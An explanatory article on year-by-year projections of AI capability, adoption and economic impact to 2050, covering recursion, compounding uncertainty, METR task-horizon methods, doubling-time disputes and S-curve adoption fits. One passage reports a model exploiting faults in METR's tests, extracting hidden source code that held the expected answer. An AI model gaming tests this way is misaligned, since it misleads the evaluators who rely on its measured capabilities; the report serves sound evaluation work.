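# Year-by-year projections of AI adoption and impact, 2025 to 2050, and how their uncertainty compounds

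## What a year-by-year projection of AI contains

A year-by-year projection of artificial intelligence (AI) describes AI and the economy with a handful of numbers, such as how hard a task AI systems can complete, what share of firms use them, how much the economy produces and how many people have jobs. The modeller fills in these numbers for a recent year, applies a set of rules to calculate the next year's, and repeats the step with the same rules until an end year such as 2050.

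People build year-by-year projections of AI for different reasons. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* is about whether faster productivity growth could repair the federal budget. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI-driven growth to a model of the climate and economy. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as lasting goals and a stable personality might exist by 2050, because such systems are candidates for moral consideration.

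### The step from one year to the next

Write $x_t$ for the state in year $t$, meaning all the numbers that the modeller tracks. The basic step is then

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\ \theta,\ \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $f$ stands for the model's equations, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, numbers that the modeller keeps fixed throughout the projection, such as the yearly growth rate of AI capability. The shock, $\varepsilon_t$, is an unpredictable change in a single year, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips. If the modeller sets every shock to zero, the starting state and the parameters determine the whole path. This kind of equation is called a recursion because each output becomes the next input.

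To get from 2025 to 2050, the modeller has to apply the equation 25 times, and any error in the figures for 2035 carries into those for 2036. Shiller likewise says that 2035 will depend a lot on what happens in 2030, and 2040 on what happens in 2035. He is fairly comfortable extending current trends to 2030, but much less so after that.

### From capability to output and jobs

The equations usually model a causal chain in which AI systems become more capable, people and firms adopt them, and output and employment change.

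*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) clearly shows the early links. It models AI capability as a single number that grows at a constant rate, $A_t = A_0 e^{gt}$. Each task has a threshold, which is higher where people have a bigger natural advantage over AI, and AI can do the task once $A_t$ passes it. Capability never falls in this model, so the set of tasks AI can do can only grow. The share of work made up of those tasks is close to what economists call exposure, which is the share that AI could technically do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

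Adoption lags behind what AI can do because firms have to check the AI's work, fit the system into what they already run and settle who is liable when it goes wrong. The model therefore includes a second factor, always below one, for the share of the work AI could do that firms have actually handed over to it. If AI could do 30% of all work and firms have handed over a fifth of that, AI does 6% of all work.

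The last step is to estimate how AI use affects output and employment. Projections commonly estimate the effect on output through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) calculates the effect on TFP by multiplying exposure, cost savings and adoption. Projecting employment requires a separate assumption, because a firm that saves an hour of work can either cut that hour or use it to produce more.

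Some projections include a feedback loop. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, extra output funds more AI development, which automates more tasks and raises output again. The modeller therefore cannot set capability for every year in advance, because the model calculates it together with output.

### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A *projection* is a path of values computed from stated assumptions, whether or not anyone thinks those assumptions are likely. A *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with probabilities. A *scenario* is a set of assumptions under which the modeller runs a projection.

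Climate scientists already distinguish projections from forecasts and predictions. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), says a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The IPCC (2018) glossary separates projections from predictions to emphasize that projections depend on assumptions about society and technology that may never come true. According to the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a weather prediction starts from today's weather and holds outside conditions constant, while a climate projection follows how averages respond as those conditions change. A long AI projection needs both a good measurement of where AI stands now and assumptions about investment, regulation and public attitudes for decades ahead.

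Epoch AI describes GATE's results as "conditional forecasts" and adds that they are not its own forecasts of what will happen. People quoting a number from GATE can easily lose this distinction and write "Epoch AI predicts", which attributes to Epoch AI a forecast it declined to make.

A scenario may or may not come with a probability. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* has two main scenarios, one in which AI affects long-run growth about as modestly as earlier information technology did and one in which it sets off a new industrial revolution. A modeller can run both without deciding which is more likely. The IPCC (2007) also allows for scenarios that serve only to explore how a system works. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by contrast, economists and other groups gave a probability for each scenario, along with forecasts for 2030 and 2050.

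Turning a single end figure into a yearly series requires an assumption about the years in between. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption of AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years and spreads it evenly, at 0.68% a year, since $1.0068^{10} \approx 1.07$. Five years of no gain followed by five years at 1.36% would produce the same total, but halfway through, the gain would be 3.4% on the even path and zero on the other. Another scenario in the paper has output growth rising in a straight line from about 2% a year in 2026 to 18% a year in 2045. The straight line is also an assumption, and someone could accept both end points but still reject it.

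### Shocks, parameters and structure

If a family is driving 600 kilometres and the driver expects to average 100 kilometres an hour, the trip should take six hours.

Suppose a lorry sheds its load on the way and delays the family by twenty minutes. This is a shock, an event they could not have planned for, and an unusually empty stretch of road later may win back some of the time. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the right values for the numbers in a model. If the family planned on 100 kilometres an hour and the car averages 90, they fall another ten kilometres behind every hour. Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether a model has the right equations and causes. If the route includes a ferry and the last boat leaves at five, dividing distance by speed was the wrong calculation, and a more careful estimate of the speed would not have revealed that.

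Parameter uncertainty about AI can be very wide, as in Shiller's example of a robot pet with a mind of sorts. He gives it a 50% chance of never reaching the market and otherwise has sales begin around 2028 to 2032. He assumes that between 0.25% and 2% of target customers buy one at the start, that sales then grow by −10% to 150% a year, and that ownership levels off at 10% to 30% of those customers. He turns these ranges into a projection with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a new value for each input and computes the resulting path to 2050. The spread of the paths reflects the spread of the inputs.

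However, it reflects only that, because every run uses the same equations and shares any error in them. For example, Shiller acknowledges that he counts AI friends, therapists and secretaries separately, although a single system might fill all three roles for the same person. He doubts that this changes the totals radically.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* concedes more broadly that no single model of this kind will capture every bottleneck in the economy. It also notes that the more bottlenecks a modeller adds to moderate the results, the harder it is to tell whether the model produced the answer or the modeller forced it.

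### Why modellers use logarithms

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On an ordinary chart, its curve is almost flat in the early years, and most of the rise comes in the last two. Its base-2 logarithm counts the doublings, so it rises by 1 each year, from 0 to 10, and plots as a straight line.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For a quantity that grows at rate $g$, the yearly step becomes

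$$\log x_{t+1} = \log x_t + \log(1+g) + \varepsilon_t$$

On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate is the slope of a line, and a shock of a given proportion has the same size however large the quantity is. A forecast of double the true value is as large an error as a forecast of half. The quantity also cannot fall below zero, as it can in a model that adds and subtracts changes in the raw values.

Shiller draws the starting share of robot-pet buyers from a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the share follows a bell curve, with 95% of draws between 0.25% and 2%. The median draw is about 0.7%, lower than the point halfway between those limits, about 1.1%. This is because the median is the same ratio from each limit, so 0.7 is nearly three times 0.25 and 2 is nearly three times 0.7.

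Adoption needs different treatment because the share of firms using AI cannot exceed 100%, and it usually levels off below that, at what modellers call the adoption ceiling.

### A three-year model by hand

The whole apparatus fits into a model small enough to run on paper. All the numbers in it are invented.

- The *task horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It starts at 10 hours and doubles every year.
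- Exposure starts at 20% of all work and rises by 5 percentage points with each doubling of the task horizon.
- Firms start by using AI for 10% of the exposed work. Each year they close half the gap to an adoption ceiling of 50%.
- For every 1% of all work that AI does, output is 0.2% higher than it would be without AI, and employment is 0.1% lower.

In year 1 the task horizon doubles from 10 hours to 20, which raises exposure from 20% to 25%. Adoption starts at 10%, 40 points below its 50% ceiling, and firms close half of that gap, raising adoption to 30%. AI therefore does 30% of 25%, or 7.5%, of all work, which raises output by 1.5% and lowers employment by 0.75%. Years 2 and 3 repeat the procedure.

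| Year | Task horizon (hours) | Exposure | Adoption (share of exposed work) | Work done by AI | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | +1.5% | −0.75% |
| 2 | 40 | 30% | 40% | 12% | +2.4% | −1.2% |
| 3 | 80 | 35% | 45% | 15.75% | +3.15% | −1.6% |

Now let the task horizon grow by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2, and leave everything else alone.

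| Year | Task horizon at ×2 (hours) | At ×2.2 | Gap | Output at ×2 | At ×2.2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +0.40% | +0.40% | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 | +1.50% | +1.54% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 40 | 48.4 | 8.4 | +2.40% | +2.51% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 80 | 106.5 | 26.5 | +3.15% | +3.34% | 0.19 |

Both gaps widen every year. The task horizon is 10% longer after one year, 21% after two and 33% after three, but the gain in output is only about 6% larger in year 3. The output gap is much smaller because exposure rises with the number of times the task horizon doubles, not with its length in hours. Under a different rule for exposure, the output gap could be much larger.

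A one-year shock lowers all later values by the same proportion, whereas the error from a wrong growth rate grows a little each year. If the growth factor is 2 again, but a chip shortage reduces it to 1.5 in year 2 alone, the task horizon runs 10, 20, 30, 60. That is a quarter below the original path in year 2 and in every year after.

The toy projection also has a flaw that does not show up in its three years. Exposure starts at 20% of all work and rises 5 points a year, so in year 17 it reaches 105%, which is impossible. Smaller yearly increases would only delay this, so the rule needs a cap.

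### The main kinds of model

Published models rarely give every link equal attention. Which quantities come out, and how far ahead, depends on what the modeller wanted to know.

| Kind of model | Example | What it outputs | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based productivity model | Arnon | TFP and GDP | 2075 |
| Feedback model | GATE, by Epoch AI | Output, investment, computing power, share of tasks automated | No stated year; unreliable close to full automation and after it |
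| Adoption model, use by use | Shiller | Number of AI systems of a certain kind | 2050 |
| Growth scenarios | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Yearly growth of output | 2045 in the straight-line scenario |
| Climate-economy model | *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* | Economic growth, warming, social cost of carbon | 2100 |
| Budget model | *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* | Federal deficits | Ten years ahead |
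| Survey of forecasters | *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | GDP growth, labour force participation | 2030 and 2050 only |

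## Projecting what AI systems can do

The toy model assumed that the task horizon doubles every year. To estimate such a rate from evidence, a modeller picks a measure of capability, fits a curve to past measurements and extends it into later years. The modeller then has to decide what a value on that curve would mean outside the test.

The best-known measure is the task horizon. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in March 2025 and has revised it several times since.

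### How METR estimates a task horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours, and the longest task takes about 30 hours.

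METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, it estimated the length instead. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a pass or a fail.

AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

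Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. For each AI system, METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the system's passes and fails. On a task of length $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% task horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer.

Solving for $t$ gives the task horizon at any success rate:

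$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals 1/4. If $\beta$ is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a system that completes 320-minute tasks 50% of the time completes 64-minute tasks 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same curve would put the 95% horizon at ten minutes, but they had too few tasks to measure success rates that high.

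*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between 50% and 80% success at about two doublings in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. At one doubling every seven months, AI systems need about 14 months to get from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length.

A task horizon of two hours means that an AI system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the system works alone, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

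### Why the doubling times disagree

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading system's task horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The line's slope means the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks instead of the previous 170, and its trend estimates varied with the start date of the data. Other groups have fitted their own trends.

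| Data | Window | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| METR, old tasks | From 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, old tasks | From 2024 | 109 days |
| METR, new tasks, older results for pre-2023 systems | From 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, new tasks | From 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, new tasks | From 2024 | 89 days |
| AISI's fit to METR's 80% horizons | From late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4 with Claude Mythos Preview |

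The last row comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2026. The "four months" figure is a fit to METR's results, though people often quote it as AISI's own measurement of AI progress. On its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later systems beat both trends.

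Most of the disagreement comes from the start date of the data. With the new tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 89. Keeping the 2024 start and swapping the old tasks for the new ones cuts it only from 109 days to 89. Lyptus Research found the same pattern in hacking tasks, with a doubling time of 9.8 months from 2019 but 5.7 months from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

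A short window makes sense if something changed in 2024. One possible change is that developers began to train AI systems to carry out long sequences of actions through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. Kwa and colleagues thought this training would probably speed up the trend, but warned that it could be a one-time boost. A short window also leaves few systems to fit, and Kwa and colleagues had seven for their 2024–2025 trend.

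The 89-day figure comes from the shortest of METR's windows and has no published confidence interval. METR's 131-day figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days and is close to AISI's four months. A later METR results file, which Poleg tracks, gives 129 days from 2023 and 188 days over the whole period. So four months summarizes the recent pace better than 89 days, but these figures don't establish whether that pace will last.

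People also quote doubling times without saying what period they cover. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, which showed about seven months.

### When the task horizon would reach a working year

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% task horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. If the trend continues, when will the task horizon reach 2,000 hours?

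That is 120,000 minutes, or 375 times the starting value. Since $\log_2 375 \approx 8.55$, the horizon has to double about eight and a half times. In general, the wait for a threshold $H$ is

$$T = D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h_0}\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting horizon and $D$ is the doubling time. At 89 days per doubling, the wait is 761 days. The table also shows a 40-hour week and a 167-hour month.

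| Threshold | Doublings needed | 89 days | 4 months | 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.9 | August 2026 | November 2026 | July 2027 |
| 167 hours | 5.0 | February 2027 | July 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 8.6 | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2030 |

The slowest rate is less than half the fastest, but the projected dates for a working year are less than three years apart, and those for a working week are 11 months apart.

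The starting value matters less. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At four months per doubling, the low end delays the 2,000-hour date by about four months and the high end brings it forward by about five. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which would delay the date by less than six weeks. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has a larger effect, moving the date from autumn 2028 to mid-2029 if the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

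Kwa and colleagues make the same point with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon was eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at the rate they used for this example. Reaching it would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half their estimate, and 4.8 years longer if the true doubling time were twice theirs.

Their main projection put a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also extends METR's trend, to a working year, and draws 10,000 samples of AI systems to get a range of dates. The range shows how much the date depends on which systems are in the data, but the systems in every sample are measured on the same set of tasks.

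### The same rates in 2050

Now keep going for 25 years. From November 2025 to November 2050 the task horizon would double 44 times at the 207-day rate, 75 times at the four-month rate and 103 times at the 89-day rate. In working years, the horizon in 2050 comes out like this:

| Doubling time | Doublings by November 2050 | Task horizon (working years) |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 44 | 50 billion |
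| 4 months | 75 | $10^{20}$ |
| 89 days | 103 | $2\times10^{28}$ |

Even the smallest of these equals about six years of full-time work by everyone alive. It is hard to say what such a task would be, let alone how METR would test it.

The fastest and slowest rates end up almost 60 doublings apart, although their dates for a working-year horizon differ by less than three years. The wait for a threshold is proportional to the doubling time, so a 10% error in the doubling time produces a 10% error in the wait. The level in a given year is $h_0\,2^{T/D}$. Because the doubling time $D$ is in the exponent, the same 10% error can change a distant level by a factor of hundreds or more.

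An error of 60 doublings does not necessarily carry over to a projection of the economy for 2050. In the toy model, each doubling adds five percentage points to exposure, which would reach 100% after 16 doublings, in late 2029 at the fastest rate and late 2034 at the slowest. Further doublings don't change the result, so the two versions give the same exposure for 2050. They differ for the years around 2030, and on anything that depends on how early the change came.

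### Where the measurements run out

At the 89-day rate, AI systems should have passed the 40-hour mark in August 2026. METR's January task set can't be used to check this, because it has no task longer than 30 hours. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The Decoder counts five tasks of 16 hours or longer. METR now labels any horizon above 16 hours measured with this set as unreliable.

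With so few long tasks, small choices matter. A March 2026 analysis by METR (2026) tried several on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours:

- Counting only the private tasks, which developers cannot have seen, lowers it to about seven hours.
- Erasing its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes lowers it to nine hours. This is an odd result, since the edited record is strictly better than the real one. But with those failures gone, the fitted curve can fall more steeply, and it crosses 50% sooner.
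- Other reasonable curves change the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times tend to be overestimates, which makes the best AI systems look more capable than they are. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

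These choices and errors matter most for the most capable systems, so they can tilt the trend line as well as shift it. The tilt seems to be small, at least for errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the paper did not test.

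*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans, and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. In METR's January table, the first GPT-4 from 2023 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025 has a horizon of an hour. Some of the growth in that period probably came from crossing this easy stretch, and extending a trend that starts in 2023 projects that growth into the future.

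AI systems can also cheat on tests. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

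The gap between 11.3 hours and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a modeller included GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule would determine the starting point for the next 25 years of projections.

METR published a replacement in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests of public models. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. According to the post's full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

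### Exponential, faster or slower

A straight line on a logarithmic chart represents exponential growth, in which every doubling takes as long as the last. Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Both fitted the 2019–2025 data poorly, whereas the exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation.

They did not test every alternative, because some can't yet be told apart from an exponential. A double exponential, in which the growth rate grows, contains the ordinary exponential as a special case. A logistic curve looks exponential until it starts to level off. METR has seen no levelling off, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the curve's ceiling.

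Suppose the task horizon starts at 320 minutes in November 2025 and its first doubling takes four months. Later doublings could also take four months each, or each could take 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon after 8 months | Reaches 2,000 hours | Horizon in November 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 20 hours | Early 2030 | 15,000 working years |
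| The same time | 21 hours | Autumn 2028 | $10^{20}$ working years |
| 10% less time | 23 hours | Late 2027 | Infinite since March 2029 |

After eight months, the three projections are still too close for METR's measurements to distinguish between them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone covered a factor of four. One of the projections stops giving a numerical value around 2030, so it provides no estimate for 2050.

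The curve reaches infinity because each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes four months, the next 3.6, then 3.24, and infinitely many of these waiting times add up to only 40 months. Kwa and colleagues give an argument for something like this. An AI system that could do every task human experts can, at any length, would have an infinite task horizon by definition, so if someone ever builds one, growth will have to become faster than exponential at some point before then. The argument doesn't show when that speed-up would begin.

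This kind of curve was the subject of a dispute in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, drew on a model that forecast when AI would match the best human programmers. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time. The pseudonymous writer titotal objected that the assumed shape of such a curve largely determines the date it predicts. If the example above started at 320 seconds instead of 320 minutes, a horizon 60 times shorter, and the first doubling still took four months, the horizon would become infinite after the same 40 months. titotal also argued that the curve fit METR's earlier data poorly.

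Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to make corrections, but he still considered faster-than-exponential growth plausible. His side's case is partly that long tasks share skills, so an AI system that can handle a month-long project may need to learn little more to handle one of two months. That is a claim about what work is like, and the data up to 2025 could neither confirm it nor rule it out. titotal's objection about the starting value stands either way, because it is arithmetic. (The AI Futures Project's later model also includes feedback from AI to AI research.)

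### An index that rises in a straight line

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace of improvement increased around April 2024. The best score has since risen roughly linearly, by about 15 points a year.

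A steady yearly rise in ECI score is consistent with METR's exponential growth in task horizon. The usual statistical model for combining test results gives each AI system an ability score and each task a difficulty. Kwa and colleagues point out that in their version, the ability score is the logarithm of the task horizon, so if the score rises by the same amount every year, the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. If 15 ECI points and three doublings of the horizon both take a year, one doubling is worth about five points.

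Over another 24 years, the index would rise from 167 to about 503 at 14 points a year, or to about 551 at 16 points a year. At five points per doubling of the task horizon, that gap of 48 points is almost ten doublings, or a factor of about 800. The spread looks small on the index because the scale is logarithmic, and nobody knows what an AI system with a score of 500 could do.

An index like this makes changes of pace easy to see. METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result. Scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's cautions: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and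 growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The public can verify little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also covers only one company, including its unreleased models. The best public score on Epoch AI's own index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, barely faster than the trend since 2024. Doubling the projected growth rate for the whole industry would go well beyond the evidence.

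### From the test to the job

METR warns against assuming that an AI system with an eight-hour task horizon can replace an employee for a day, and the same caution applies to equating a 2,000-hour horizon with a year of an employee's work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the human times had no background in the project, which made them more like new hires than experienced staff.

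Kwa and colleagues measured how much familiarity with the code matters by having contractors fix problems in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI systems performed about as one would expect from the contractors' times. If the relevant comparison is an experienced employee, the task horizon should be 5 to 18 times shorter. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which at the four-month rate delays the autumn 2028 date by 9 to 17 months.

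They also scored tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features, such as a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On tasks shorter than an hour, however, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This suggests that messiness delays progress by a fixed amount without slowing it, at least within the narrow range they could test.

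More recent evidence is less favourable. In METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems that a computer marks instantly, but they have no automatic way to mark research ideas.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter task horizons on real research work than METR's chart or *AI 2027* imply. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those projections. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. But if he is right that the gap is widening, delaying every date by a year or so would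 not correct a model's projections. The model would need a separate doubling time for real work, and a 25-year projection is far more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting horizon.

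## Projecting how many people and firms use AI

New technologies seldom spread fastest in their first year, as adoption did in the toy model. A few people or firms try them first, then growth picks up, and it slows once most of the likely users have adopted them. Plotted against time, the share of people or firms using the technology looks like a stretched S.

### Two formulas for an S-curve

One reason for the shape is that firms differ in how much they gain from AI. Suppose AI gets a little cheaper and better every year, and each firm starts using it once the benefit exceeds the cost. A few firms start at once and a few wait for decades, but most are in between, so the middle years bring the most new users. The other reason is that people learn from colleagues and competitors what a technology is good for, which takes time while few of them use it.

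The simplest S-curve is the logistic function:

$$A(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-m)}}$$

$A(t)$ is the share of firms using AI in year $t$, and $K$ is the adoption ceiling. The midpoint $m$ is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and changing it moves the whole curve earlier or later. The speed $r$ sets how steep the curve is. Adoption takes about $4.4/r$ years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, or 11 years if $r$ is 0.4.

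A logistic curve has no beginning, because the share is never quite zero. Frank Bass, who studied marketing, published a model in 1969 that explains how spread gets started. If $F$ is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F)$$

Here $p$ is the rate at which people adopt independently, for example after seeing an advertisement, and $q$ is the strength of imitation, which matters more as $F$ grows. Multiplying $F$ by the ceiling gives the share of the whole population that has adopted.

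With invented values of 0.02 for $p$ and 0.4 for $q$, about 2% of eventual adopters join in the first year, nearly all of them independently. By the time half have joined, imitation has ten times as much effect as independent adoption. Growth peaks after $\ln(q/p)/(p+q)$ years, which is 7.1 years here. Doubling $p$ shortens this to 5.2 years, and doubling $q$ instead shortens it to 4.5. If $q$ is zero, growth is fastest at the start, as in the toy model. If $p$ is zero, adoption can't start without existing users, but once there are a few, the curve is logistic with $r=q$.

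### Why early data don't fix the ceiling

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that about 18% said yes after the Bureau broadened the question in November 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, puts the share at 22% by the end of July 2026. If adoption follows a logistic curve through both points, what share of firms will use AI at the end of 2035?

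The logistic formula can be rearranged to

$$\ln\frac{A}{K-A}=r(t-m)$$

The left side rises in a straight line over time, so two observations determine $r$ and $m$ once the modeller has picked $K$.

With a ceiling of 100%, the left side rises from $\ln(18/82)=-1.52$ to $\ln(22/78)=-1.27$. That is 0.25 in 0.69 years, so $r$ is 0.36 a year. After another 9.43 years, at the end of 2035, the left side reaches 2.16, and $A=100/(1+e^{-2.16})$, or 90%.

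With a ceiling of 40%, the left side rises from $\ln(18/22)=-0.20$ to $\ln(22/18)=0.20$, so $r$ is 0.58. By the end of 2035 the left side reaches 5.69, so $A=40/(1+e^{-5.69})$, or just under 40%.

| Ceiling | Speed $r$ | Midpoint | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.58 | March 2026 | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| 60% | 0.44 | October 2027 | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.36 | January 2030 | 32% | 59% | 90% |

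All three curves fit the two observations perfectly, and they are still within three percentage points of each other at the end of 2027. The figure for 2035 depends mostly on the ceiling the modeller chooses.

More observations haven't settled it so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from a consultancy that republishes the Census series, gives unrounded values of 17.3% for mid-November and 21.8% for late July. Using those raises the 90% to 93% and leaves the 40% alone. The reading for early October 2026 was 24.6%. The curves with ceilings of 40% and 100% predicted 23.1% and 23.2%, so both were too low by about a point and a half, and the difference between them was far too small for a survey to detect. (The series fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks early in 2026, which gives an idea of the noise.)

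The percentage growth rate is the usual evidence for a ceiling, because it falls steadily along any logistic curve and falls sooner if the ceiling is low. In the Census series, it rose from about 0.6% a week between November and July to 1.2% a week between July and October, which cannot happen on a logistic curve with any ceiling.

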